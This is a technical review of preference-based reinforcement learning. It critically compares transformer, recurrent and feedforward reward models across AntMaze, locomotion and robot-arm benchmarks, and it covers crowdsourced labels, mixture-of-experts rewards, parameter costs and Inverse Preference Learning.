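The reported labelling times are hard to believe. According to Kim and colleagues, each dataset of 500 comparisons took at most ten minutes to label. That is at most 1.2 seconds per comparison, less than the length of a single clip. Either the labellers decided before the clips had finished, or the figure is wrong.

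All three reward models trained on the same comparisons. The feedforward and recurrent models used the standard formula with equal weights. Policy training used implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, with its original settings. Kim and colleagues repeated reward training and policy training with eight seeds. Because every run used the same comparisons, the variation between runs doesn't reflect how results depend on which pairs the labellers saw.

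### Results with human labels

In the table, a score of 0 in AntMaze or locomotion corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The Robosuite figures are percentage success rates.

| Tasks | Labels | Feedforward | Recurrent | Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
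| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

AntMaze provides the best evidence for the transformer. With human labels, the transformer beat the feedforward network on all four datasets, each time by about three standard errors or more. The recurrent model scored far below the transformer on three of the four and never succeeded in the large maze with diverse data. Access to history alone was therefore not enough to produce the transformer's scores.

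The locomotion result depends mostly on one dataset. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the average score was 11.6 with the feedforward reward and 84.5 with the transformer. This gap accounts for 86% of the difference between their locomotion averages. On the other three datasets, the average was 79.4 with the feedforward reward and 83.5 with the transformer.

The feedforward scores on that hopper dataset had a standard deviation of 30.3, which is roughly what one good run and seven failures would give. If so, the network could represent a good enough reward but rarely learned one. Hejna and Sadigh later averaged 70.2 on the same dataset with a re-tuned feedforward network. Hopper episodes also end when the robot falls, so a constant offset in the reward, which comparisons can't determine, may affect whether staying upright gives a higher return than falling.

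On some of the datasets, scores hardly differ between reward models. On the walker's medium-expert data, for example, all three learned rewards and the true reward gave scores between 107 and 111. Shin et al. (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that even a trivial reward function led to good policies in many offline tasks. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the reward model learned much from the comparisons.

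In Robosuite, the transformer's average was only 1.9 points above the feedforward network's, and the feedforward network scored higher on the cube-lifting task with data from mixed operators.

The scores measure the benchmark's reward rather than the labellers' preferences, and the two sometimes conflict. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the AntMaze policies by eye, without knowing which reward model each policy was trained with. They preferred the policies trained with the transformer. They skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, so the result covers only pairs with a visible difference.

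They also plotted the rewards and weights for one successful and one failed segment from the large maze. The reward rose as the ant approached the goal and fell when it flipped over. The weights jumped when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped. A person would probably notice the same moments, but two segments can't show how often the weights pick out such moments. The plots also don't show that the weights improved the policy.

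### A teacher without memory

The benchmark's reward depends only on the current state and action, and the scripted teacher weights every step equally, so the standard model's assumptions hold exactly. A feedforward network should therefore be able to learn the reward, but the transformer still scored almost twice as high as the feedforward network in AntMaze.

If the transformer's advantage came from modelling the judge's memory, it should shrink when the judge is a script without memory. On average, it shrinks only from 29.2 points to 23.7. But the average combines two quite different patterns:

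| AntMaze dataset | Feedforward, human | Transformer, human | Feedforward, scripted | Transformer, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 31.1 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Large, play | 24.3 | 42.4 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| Medium, diverse | 19.4 | 65.3 | 4.3 | 68.1 |
| Large, diverse | 5.9 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 44.5 |

With scripted labels, the transformer's lead falls from 39 and 18 points to 1 and 2 on the play datasets, but grows from 46 and 14 points to 64 and 29 on the diverse datasets. Human memory can't explain the lead on the diverse datasets, since it is larger without a human judge, but it could still explain the lead on the play datasets.

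Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a better-shaped reward that guides the policy to the goal. Such guidance matters in AntMaze because, by their description, the benchmark's reward is zero except close to the goal. The transformer could therefore beat the feedforward network by guiding the policy better, even if its reward is no closer to the true one. But this doesn't explain why the guidance needs history. A reward for being near the goal depends only on the ant's position, so a feedforward network can represent it too.

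The learned weights are another possible explanation. If only the steps near the goal earn a reward, a few steps can determine the label for a whole segment. The standard model initially spreads credit over all 100 steps, whereas the transformer can concentrate it on the steps that best predict the label. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation against the one based on history.

It is also unclear how informative the AntMaze labels were. If the reward were zero away from the goal, most random pairs would be ties. For example, if 5% of segments reached the goal, both segments would have a total reward of zero in about 90% of pairs. But in one of the paper's examples, the script labels one segment as better because its ant is closer to the goal, which suggests that the labels may have come from a reward based on distance. Both rewards are Markovian, but they would give the models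 very different amounts of information.

The transformer's lead over the feedforward network also nearly disappears in locomotion when the labels are scripted, falling from 21.3 points to 0.5. The memory explanation predicts this, but the hopper's medium-replay data again has a large influence. The feedforward network scored 62.8 on that data with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones. The recurrent model had the best locomotion average with scripted labels, mainly because the transformer scored only 39.1 on the hopper's medium-expert data, with a standard deviation of 29.3.

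### Other reasons why human labels differ

Human labels can depart from the standard model for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, the script doesn't account for which way the ant is heading. But a robot's state usually includes its velocity, so a feedforward network can penalise movement away from the goal. It can also detect and penalise an upside-down ant. A designer could add both penalties to the script, and the reward would still be Markovian.

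People may also judge the quality of decisions instead of the rewards they bring. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* bases its preference model on regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. An ant that walks away from a nearby goal has high regret, even if its position earns more reward than a distant ant's position on the right path. A transformer trained on labels that reflect regret might do well because its flexible rewards approximate regret, and its score would look like evidence for memory.

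People can also judge an action by what happens afterwards. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between a gamble, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and a safe action with a reward of zero. In the paper's small set of comparisons, the winning gamble appears more often than the losing one. The standard model gives part of the credit for each win to the decision to gamble, so it learns to prefer the gamble even though the safe action is better on average.

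Gao and colleagues condition each step's reward on later steps, then average over the outcomes that are likely given the unlabelled data. The Preference Transformer computes each step's reward without access to later steps. Later steps can affect the weights it gives those rewards, but the policy is trained without the weights.

### What changed along with history

The comparison between the three models doesn't isolate the effect of history. Going from the feedforward network to the recurrent one adds history but also changes the network's form and size. Going from the recurrent network to the transformer keeps the history, adds learned weights and changes the form and size again. In AntMaze with human labels, the first step raised the average by 4.1 points and the second by 25.1. The larger second gain doesn't show that the weights matter more than history, because both steps also changed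 the network's form and size.

Model size could also explain the transformer's results. By Hejna and Sadigh's count, the transformer method has more than eight times as many parameters as the feedforward one. Kim and colleagues doubled the width of the LSTM's hidden layers to bring it closer to the transformer in size, but they left the feedforward network at two layers of 256 units. They say they chose a small transformer for speed, and that more attention layers and more training could improve it. They report no scores for different model sizes in the main experiments.

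Training settings differed too. The feedforward network had a learning rate of 0.0003, while the transformer's was 0.0001, with a gradual increase at the start and decrease afterwards. The transformer also had weight decay and 10% dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. These settings may matter a great deal with so little data. The transformer's batch size was 256, larger than the smallest datasets, so 10,000 updates could mean about 10,000 passes over the same 100 comparisons.

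Two changes to the transformer would separate the main explanations while leaving most of the network and all the training settings unchanged. Restricting each step's attention to its own state and action would remove history, and replacing the learned weights with equal ones would remove the weighting. Training all four combinations on the same labels would show how much history and weighting each contribute, and whether the transformer still beats the feedforward network without either. The published experiments don't test these changes. They show that the full model can learn a useful AntMaze reward from 100 to 1,000 comparisons, and that two alternatives did much worse in the same setting.

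### Double backflips

In a separate online test, Kim and colleagues trained the hopper to turn two backflips in each jump, a behaviour that no benchmark reward describes. They followed PEBBLE's training loop, and a person answered 100 comparisons every 10,000 steps. Three rounds, or 300 comparisons, were enough. For this test, they used a larger transformer with three layers and eight heads.

The agent trained with a feedforward reward failed to learn the double backflip. Kim and colleagues report on their project page that the agent had trouble landing, and that they trained both reward models on the same 300 comparisons under identical conditions.

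The researchers chose the task because the reward has to depend on the number of rotations. Whether this requires memory depends on how the state records the body's angle. If the angle returns to zero after a full turn, a feedforward network can't distinguish one rotation from two because the hopper looks the same after each. If the angle keeps growing, the current state contains a count of rotations, but the network still has to work out where each jump began. A feedforward network can also encourage several rotations indirectly by rewarding fast spinning and height. This method rewards spinning more easily than landing after exactly two turns, and that difference would fit the problem described on the project page.

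The evidence consists of videos, with no success rates or number of seeds reported. If the two models trained on exactly the same pairs, at least one agent also learned partly from clips of behaviour it hadn't produced. Those clips may not have shown its own mistakes, which could have put it at a disadvantage. The result shows that a transformer reward can work online with 300 comparisons, but it is only weak evidence that a feedforward reward can't.

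### Giving the policy some history

In the main experiments, the policy received only the current state but trained on a reward that depended on the history. Hejna and Sadigh call this combination "theoretically inconsistent", because implicit Q-learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues tested a simple remedy, which was to give the policy and its value functions the predicted reward from the previous step as an extra input.

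| Tasks | Reward model | Current state only | With previous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Recurrent | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| AntMaze | Transformer | 49.4 | 37.8 |
| Locomotion | Recurrent | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| Locomotion | Transformer | 83.7 | 76.9 |

All four averages fell, although both reward models did better on the hopper's medium-expert data. Kim and colleagues suspect that implicit Q-learning performed worse because its developers had tuned it for policies that don't use history.

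The extra input may also have been too crude. One number can't summarise 100 steps of history, and the previous reward often has little to do with the event that matters. In the corridor with the key, the reward for standing in the middle cell may be the same whether or not the agent has the key, in which case the policy couldn't use it to tell the difference. Early and colleagues gave their policies the reward model's whole hidden state, which passes on its memory much more directly. The Preference Transformer computes each reward from the full window of 100 steps, so it has no such compact state to pass on.

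## Later comparisons of transformers with feedforward reward networks

The transformer's apparent lead over feedforward reward networks depends on how well the feedforward network is trained. On the eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets, policies trained with Kim and colleagues' transformer averaged 79.2, and those trained with their feedforward network averaged 67.6. Hejna and Sadigh later trained a new feedforward reward network on the same human labels, and the resulting policies averaged 83.7.

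### A better-trained feedforward network

The new network has two layers of 256 units, the same as the old one, so extra capacity can't explain the gain. Hejna and Sadigh changed the training, tuning the network carefully and using random crops of the segments (64 steps out of 100, or 32 out of 50). Each crop keeps the label of the full segment. A 100-step segment has 37 possible crops, so training no longer repeats the same few hundred sums, and the labels become harder to memorise.

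Some crops carry the wrong label. For example, if a hopper lost a comparison only because it fell in the last ten steps, 27 of the 37 crops leave out the fall. Cropping still helped, with a large effect on the hopper and a smaller one on the can-moving task.

The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations across seeds for the two models of most interest.

| Dataset | Feedforward, original | Feedforward, re-tuned | Transformer | True reward |
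|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 83.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.8 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 73.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 72.1 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 73.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.3 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 107.8 |
| Lift cube, skilled operator | 84.8 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 91.8 ± 5.9 | 96.8 |
| Lift cube, mixed operators | 91.0 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 86.8 ± 6.0 | 86.8 |
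| Move can, skilled operator | 68.0 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 69.7 ± 5.9 | 74.5 |
| Move can, mixed operators | 47.5 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 50.5 ± 6.5 | 56.3 |

The re-tuned network beats the transformer on five of the eight datasets, including all four with the robot arm. But nearly all of its lead in the average comes from the hopper's medium-expert data, where policy training is erratic even with the true reward. On the other seven datasets the two models are effectively tied, averaging 81.0 and 80.7.

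Tuning did not make the feedforward network fully reliable either. On the hopper's medium-replay data, its standard deviation is 35.0, compared with 4.1 for the transformer, so some runs must still have gone badly.

The two sets of scores are not fully comparable. Hejna and Sadigh ran five seeds of their own network and copied the transformer's scores, which come from eight seeds and different code. They also considered cropping unusable for rewards that depend on history, so the transformer received neither the crops nor the extra tuning. The re-run omits AntMaze, where the transformer's lead had been largest.

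They also tested a much simpler reward, a linear function of random projections of the states and actions, fitted with a Bayesian method. It averaged 63.4, only about four points below the original feedforward network. It scored 85.1 on the hopper's medium-expert data, more than the transformer, so a weak model can evidently be good enough on some of these datasets. On the walker's medium-replay data, however, it scored 10.3.

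### Two thousand crowdsourced comparisons

Kim and colleagues had labelled their comparisons themselves, at most 1,000 per dataset. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 labellers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave the labellers written criteria and five worked examples, and discarded work that agreed too little with a small set of expert answers. Each of their locomotion datasets has 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments.

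The transformer follows Kim and colleagues' design. Yuan and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of three feedforward networks with three layers of 256 units, so only the feedforward side benefits from averaging. They trained policies on each reward with three offline algorithms: implicit Q-learning, which Kim and colleagues also used; conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the data; and TD3+BC, which penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions. Each result is an average over three seeds.

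They also repeated all the experiments with a scripted teacher. The following tally shows in how many combinations of dataset and algorithm each reward gave the higher average score.

| Tasks | Crowdsourced: transformer ahead | Crowdsourced: feedforward ahead | Scripted: transformer ahead | Scripted: feedforward ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 18 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 12 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
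| Robot hand (9 datasets) | 17 | 7 | 16 | 7 |

(The remaining results are ties.) In locomotion tasks, the transformer outperforms the feedforward network in two thirds of the comparisons that use human labels, but does worse in more than three quarters of those that use scripted labels. The memory explanation predicts this reversal, as well as the pattern in Kim and colleagues' locomotion results.

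Besides memory, regularisation is a possible explanation. Crowdsourced labels are less consistent than scripted ones, and the transformer was trained with dropout and weight decay, which both discourage a network from memorising odd labels. The reversal also doesn't appear in the robot-hand tasks, in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

The counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Many margins are tiny, especially on the robot hand, where many scores are close to zero whichever reward is used. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each dataset and its labels are used three times, once per algorithm, so a poor set of labels can spoil all three results.

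### The policy algorithm decides much of the result

Splitting the crowdsourced results by algorithm changes the picture. With TD3+BC the transformer wins 17 contests and loses 3. With conservative Q-learning it wins 17 and loses 6. With implicit Q-learning it wins 13 and loses 11, which is close to even. The averages for locomotion vary a good deal as well:

| Policy algorithm | Feedforward | Transformer | True reward |
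|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 50.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 |
| TD3+BC | 51.9 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

The feedforward reward with implicit Q-learning has the highest average score on crowdsourced preferences. Replacing implicit Q-learning with conservative Q-learning lowers that average by 23 points, a larger change than any from switching between feedforward and transformer rewards. A designer using a feedforward reward may therefore gain more from changing the policy algorithm than from changing the reward model.

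The feedforward reward's four-point lead with implicit Q-learning again comes from one dataset, hopper medium-replay, where the feedforward reward scored 87.1 and the transformer scored 22.7. On the other eight datasets, the transformer averages 74.9 and the feedforward reward 71.6.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, particularly where rewards are sparse, and suggest that it picks out key events as people do. The locomotion results give some support to the claim about stability. The transformer's typical standard deviation across seeds was lower with all three algorithms, including 1.6 against 3.1 with implicit Q-learning and 8.8 against 19.4 with TD3+BC. But a low standard deviation only means that the runs scored similarly, even if they all scored badly. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the transformer averaged 22.7 with a standard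 deviation of 0.8, so it failed consistently.

The claim about sparse rewards is harder to defend. On AntMaze, the standard sparse-reward task in these comparisons, implicit Q-learning averaged 56.1 with the transformer reward and 55.9 with the feedforward one. With the same algorithm, the transformer led by 4.8 points on the robot hand, but one hammering dataset accounted for more than four fifths of that lead. The feedforward scores on that dataset had a standard deviation of 62 over three seeds, roughly what two good runs and one bad run would produce.

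Their experiments also include convolutional reward networks, which process images, for five Atari games. In all five, policies did better when the reward networks were trained on crowdsourced labels than on scripted ones. In Breakout, they scored 33.5 with crowdsourced labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. The experiments tested no other architecture on these games, so they don't show how convolutional reward networks compare with transformers.

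### A reward that repeats every 200 steps

Tu and colleagues used the same crowdsourced labels for locomotion to compare transformer and feedforward rewards, training policies on each for the three medium-replay datasets. The policies trained on the transformer's rewards did worse, and their scores fluctuated strongly during training. The researchers therefore chose an ensemble of three feedforward networks for their own method.

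To find the cause, they plotted the reward that each model gave at every step of a 712-step hopper episode that ends in a fall. The feedforward reward followed the hopper's jumps, landings and final fall. The transformer's reward hardly responded to them, and over the first 600 steps it instead rose and fell in a 200-step cycle.

A cycle of 200 steps is suspicious because the training segments were 200 steps long. A transformer trained on them has no learned position vectors for step 201 and beyond. To get around this, Tu and colleagues describe cutting a long episode into 200-step pieces and scoring each piece separately. But the model's history then restarts at each cut, so step 200 is scored using 199 earlier steps and step 201 using none, although the hopper may be doing much the same thing at both. The reward therefore depends on the position within the piece. The policy and its Q-function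 don't receive that position as input, so the variation is noise to them.

The explanation is convincing for this way of assigning rewards, but it doesn't apply to all transformers. Kim and colleagues' sliding window avoids the problem by giving every step after the opening of an episode the same amount of history. It takes more computation, since an episode of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 passes through the model instead of five passes over separate pieces of 200 steps.

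Yuan and colleagues also used the sliding window, so extrapolation to long episodes can't explain why their transformer failed on the hopper's medium-replay data with implicit Q-learning. The cause may again be the reward's undetermined constant offset, which matters for a robot whose episodes end in a fall. The feedforward outputs were bounded between −1 and 1, which limits the offset. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the fact that a different model has trouble with the hopper in each study.

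The trace also covers only one episode. It shows a clear fault, and a designer could check for the same fault with little effort by plotting the learned reward along a few long episodes before training any policy.

### Several experts for conflicting labels

With 100 people labelling, some will care more about speed and others about a steady gait. *PrefMoE*, from May 2026, tries to give the reward model room for several criteria at once. It starts from a transformer called PrefMMT, which processes the states and the actions in separate streams before combining them. Four experts then each combine the streams in their own way and produce a reward for every step. A small network called a router reads a summary of the whole segment and assigns each expert a weight. With $g_k$ as the weight of expert $k$ and $\hat r_t^{\,k}$ as its reward at step $t$, the final reward is

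$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\,\hat r_t^{\,k}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k = 1$$

An extra term in the loss pushes the average weight of each expert towards one quarter. Without it, the router soon sends everything to one expert.

The average scores below are from runs with implicit Q-learning and five seeds. The last group of tasks comes from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and is scored by success rate.

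| Tasks | Feedforward | Single transformer | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze (2 datasets) | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| MetaWorld (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

(The six locomotion scores for the four experts actually average 83.5.) The single transformer beats the feedforward network on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception is closing a window, where all the models score between 73 and 76.

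Going from one expert to two raised the locomotion average by 4.2 points, and going to four raised it by another 2.7. The one-expert model is identical to PrefMMT, so this is one of the cleaner tests of capacity in the field. However, the test did not include a single transformer with as many parameters as the four-expert model, so it cannot separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

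The experts are also limited in how they can handle disagreement between labellers. The router receives the segment but not the labeller's identity, so if two people disagree about the same pair, the model makes the same prediction for both, as a single network would. Experts can help only if different criteria matter for different kinds of behaviour, such as a steady gait for a stumbling robot and speed for a robot that already walks well.

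In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while holding the number of comparisons constant. The two models performed about equally with 10 annotators. With more annotators, the single transformer got worse, while the four-expert model hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the experts help with conflicting criteria.

In the other experiment, the researchers flipped an additional 10%, 20% or 30% of the locomotion labels. For every 10% of labels flipped, the single transformer lost about 6.8 points and the four-expert model lost about 3.4. Random flips don't follow any criterion, so they gave the experts nothing new to specialise in. The four-expert model may have lost less because it averages several models, as an ordinary ensemble does.

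When many labels were flipped, filtering them also helped more than using history, which let a feedforward model overtake a transformer. The researchers adapted RIME, a method that trains three feedforward networks and ignores or temporarily reverses labels that appear to be wrong. Its score fell by only 2.5 points for each 10% of labels flipped. With 30% flipped, it averaged 59.8 against 57.0 for the single transformer, although it had been ten points behind with no labels flipped.

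Some of the explanations in *PrefMoE* need care. For example, *PrefMoE* attributes the single transformer's narrow win over the four experts in the medium maze to the maze's simple layout, but the four experts have the higher reported score, 65.1 to 60.4.

### AntMaze again

Kim and colleagues' best evidence for the transformer came from AntMaze, and two of the later studies also used AntMaze with the same offline algorithm. The table compares their scores with the originals and includes the problematic hopper dataset. F is the feedforward reward and T is the single transformer.

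| Dataset | Kim and colleagues: F | T | Yuan and colleagues: F | T | *PrefMoE*: F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, play | 31.1 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 65.3 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| AntMaze large, play | 24.3 | 42.4 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 6.4 | 36.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 22.7 | 27.5 | 78.6 |

In the two mazes, the transformer's scores differ by at most about 10 points across the studies, while the feedforward scores differ by more than 40. The size of the transformer's lead therefore depends mostly on how well the feedforward baseline scores.

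The same holds for all four AntMaze datasets that Kim and colleagues used. With human labels, their transformer averaged 49.4 and their feedforward network 20.2, a lead of 29 points for the transformer. When Yuan and colleagues trained both, the transformer averaged 51.1 and the feedforward network 51.7, both close to the true reward's average of 52.9.

*PrefMoE* attributes the weak feedforward scores in AntMaze to a structural limit. It argues that a reward based on one step at a time can't show whether the ant is on a good path, however clean the labels are. This is hard to reconcile with a feedforward score of 49.9 in the large maze on labels from the same crowdsourced collection. The feedforward ensemble trained by Yuan and colleagues also averaged 81.2 on the six locomotion datasets that the two studies share, which is 20 points more than the feedforward network in *PrefMoE* and more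 than its single transformer.

Differences in training may account for part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues averaged three networks with bounded outputs and trained them at a learning rate of 0.0003. *PrefMoE* trained every reward model on the same schedule, with the learning rate of 0.0001 and batch size of 256 that Kim and colleagues had chosen for their transformer. A shared schedule can favour the model it was first tuned for. Finding out which difference matters would require running both feedforward designs in the same code.

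### What each study held fixed

| Comparison | Labels | The same for both models | Different, apart from form, size and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | 100 or 500, from Kim and colleagues | Datasets, labels, policy algorithm | Tuning, cropping, code, number of seeds |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowdsourced (2,000 in locomotion) and scripted | Datasets, labels, policy algorithms | Three networks against one, bounded outputs, learning rate, dropout |
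| Tu and colleagues | 2,000, crowdsourced | Datasets, labels | How each model scores long episodes |
| *PrefMoE*, feedforward and transformer | Crowdsourced; 10 annotators for MetaWorld | Datasets, labels, policy algorithm, training schedule | Separate streams for states and actions |
| *PrefMoE*, one and four experts | Crowdsourced | All of the above, and the amount of history | Extra term in the loss |

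Only the comparison of experts keeps the amount of history constant. None of the four studies removes the transformer's access to earlier steps without other changes, so they don't establish whether that access was what helped.

### The number of comparisons

If a transformer has lower approximation error and higher estimation error, it should do relatively badly with few labels and catch up as the number of labels grows. Hejna and Sadigh's re-runs on eight datasets fit this pattern. On the four datasets with 100 comparisons, the re-tuned feedforward network averages 96.8 and the transformer 85.1. On the four with 500, the transformer averages 73.3 and the feedforward network 70.7. But the datasets with 100 comparisons also contain the most expert behaviour, and the hopper's medium-expert data alone accounts for 8.5 of the feedforward network's 11.7-point lead on them.

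The AntMaze results suggest the opposite. The transformer did much better than the feedforward network with Kim and colleagues' 100 to 1,000 comparisons, but the feedforward ensemble matched it on the larger crowdsourced collection. The labellers and the feedforward design also changed, so these results can't settle the question either.

A proper test would train a transformer and a feedforward network on nested subsets of one set of labels. Two studies have done part of this for feedforward rewards. Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of scripted comparisons from 500 to 4,000 on five robot-arm tasks. Success at opening a drawer rose from 66% to 95%, while success at sliding a plate was about 55% at both ends of the range. Tu and colleagues trained feedforward rewards on fractions of the 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons and found that their method still did well with fewer. Neither study measured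 how a transformer's performance changes with the number of labels, although the crowdsourced labels needed to do so are public.

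## What a reward network costs in parameters and tuning

A reward model also takes memory and time to train, and it has hyperparameters to tune. Hejna and Sadigh counted the parameters of four systems that train a policy with implicit Q-learning. Three have a separate reward model and the fourth, Inverse Preference Learning, has none, so subtracting its total from each of the other totals gives the size of that system's reward model.

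| Reward model | Whole system | Reward model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,942,218 | 2,663,681 |
| Recurrent | 508,746 | 230,209 |
| Feedforward | 348,426 | 69,889 |
| None | 278,537 | 0 |

The feedforward reward network for the hopper takes 14 inputs, 11 for the state and 3 for the action. Counting biases, the first layer of 256 units has 3,840 parameters, the second has 65,792 and the output has 257. The total is 69,889, which matches the difference in the table.

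The remaining 278,537 parameters belong to two Q-networks, a policy network and a value network, which estimates the future reward from each state. Each of the four networks has about 70,000 parameters. A feedforward reward model adds one more network of about that size, which makes the system 25% larger. By this count, the transformer reward model makes the system more than ten times as large.

The largest of these systems, the transformer, takes up only about 12 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The finished policy has about 70,000 parameters whichever reward model is used to train it, unless it also needs the reward model's hidden state, as in the experiments by Early and colleagues.

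### Which transformer the count describes

The transformer's figure looks too high for the model that produced the benchmark scores. A transformer layer of width d typically has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in the attention and 8d² in the two fully connected layers after it. That is about 0.79 million weights at a width of 256. Kim and colleagues list one such layer for their benchmark experiments, followed by the preference attention layer, which adds about 0.13 million. The input layers and position vectors should bring the total to between 0.95 and 1.2 million, depending on how many positions the model can store.

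A model with three layers of width 256, a table of 1,001 position vectors, input and normalisation layers, and an output network with 128 hidden units has 2,663,681 parameters, which matches the difference exactly. Kim and colleagues report using three layers only for the double backflip, so either Hejna and Sadigh counted a larger model than the one that produced the benchmark scores, or the benchmark model was larger than its published description.

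If the published description is right, the transformer is about 14 to 17 times as large as the feedforward reward model, instead of 38 times. The whole transformer system is then four to five times as large as Inverse Preference Learning.

### Training time

Training the reward model takes much less time than training the policy. On one graphics card, Kim and colleagues needed less than ten minutes to train their transformer reward model on 1,000 AntMaze comparisons, and about an hour to train a policy on its rewards. Removing the reward model would have saved at most about a seventh of the total training time.

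The savings are larger when the networks take images as input and the method also drops the Q-function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) compares a system containing a reward model, a Q-function, a value function and a policy with one that trains only a policy. The first had 9.6 million parameters and took 16.5 hours for 200,000 training steps, while the second had 2.1 million and took 10.2 hours. These figures don't isolate the savings from removing the reward model, because the second system drops three kinds of network at once.

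### The choices a reward network adds

A designer has to choose each reward network's architecture, size, learning rate and batch size, and when to stop training. Judging a single setting by the policies it produces would take about eight hours with eight seeds, at the speed Kim and colleagues report. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons is faster but uses labels that could have trained it. If a designer holds back 20 comparisons out of 100, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, too large to separate most settings. According to Hejna and Sadigh, many researchers hold back no labels and stop training when the accuracy reaches a fixed threshold.

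They trained the feedforward reward model for different numbers of steps and then trained policies with each version. With too few steps, the model underfitted the comparisons, and with too many it overfitted them. Both made the policies worse. The model easily underfitted on the walker's medium-replay data and in a drawer-opening task with 500 comparisons, and it easily overfitted on the walker's medium-expert data.

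One reason may be the number of labels. In the main experiments, the reward model trained for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 8, so it made about 320 passes over the 500 comparisons for the medium-replay data but 1,600 passes over the 100 for the medium-expert data. This explanation is uncertain because the two datasets also contain different behaviour. A number of steps that works on one dataset can be wrong for another, even with the same robot and network.

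Hejna and colleagues tuned all their methods with 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings for other numbers of comparisons. The system with a reward model sometimes did worse with more comparisons per segment, and the researchers suspected that the reward model was underfitting.

### Reading a reward off the Q-function

Inverse Preference Learning removes these choices by removing the network. It starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the Q-value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows:

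$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Here V(s′) is the expected future reward from the next state s′ under the policy. Rearranging the equation gives the reward that a Q-function implies:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and the discount factor is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 0.99 × 9 = 1.09. For a fixed policy, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one, so the Q-function already holds all the information that a separate reward network would.

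The next step is to put the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_Q(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_Q(\sigma^1)-R_Q(\sigma^2))}}, \qquad R_Q(\sigma) = \sum_t r_Q(s_t,a_t)$$

Each comparison now adjusts the Q-function directly. But a Q-function can fit the comparisons while describing a poor policy, so the algorithm alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and moving V towards the value of better actions. In the version based on implicit Q-learning, V moves towards the higher Q-values among the recorded actions.

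The reward's undetermined constant is also a problem, because the updates that improve the policy can keep pushing it up, and the Q-values with it. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the size of the rewards:

$$L(Q) = -\sum\left[\,y\log P_Q(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log P_Q(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

The average in the last term covers both the compared segments and the unlabelled behaviour. The penalty keeps the rewards near zero and gives the loss a minimum even when the labels contain no contradictions. If a table stores the Q-values and the penalty covers every state and action, the method provably converges to the best policy for the penalised reward, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

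Capacity still matters without a reward network. The Q-network has the same 69,889 parameters as the feedforward reward model, and it can presumably fit a few hundred arbitrary labels just as easily. The implied reward is also Markovian. Making it depend on history would require a Q-function that takes the history as input, and usually a policy that does too.

### Results with human labels

On the eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets with human labels, policies from Inverse Preference Learning averaged 79.2, the same as policies trained with the transformer. Policies trained with the re-tuned feedforward reward averaged 4.5 points higher, again mostly because of the hopper's medium-expert data.

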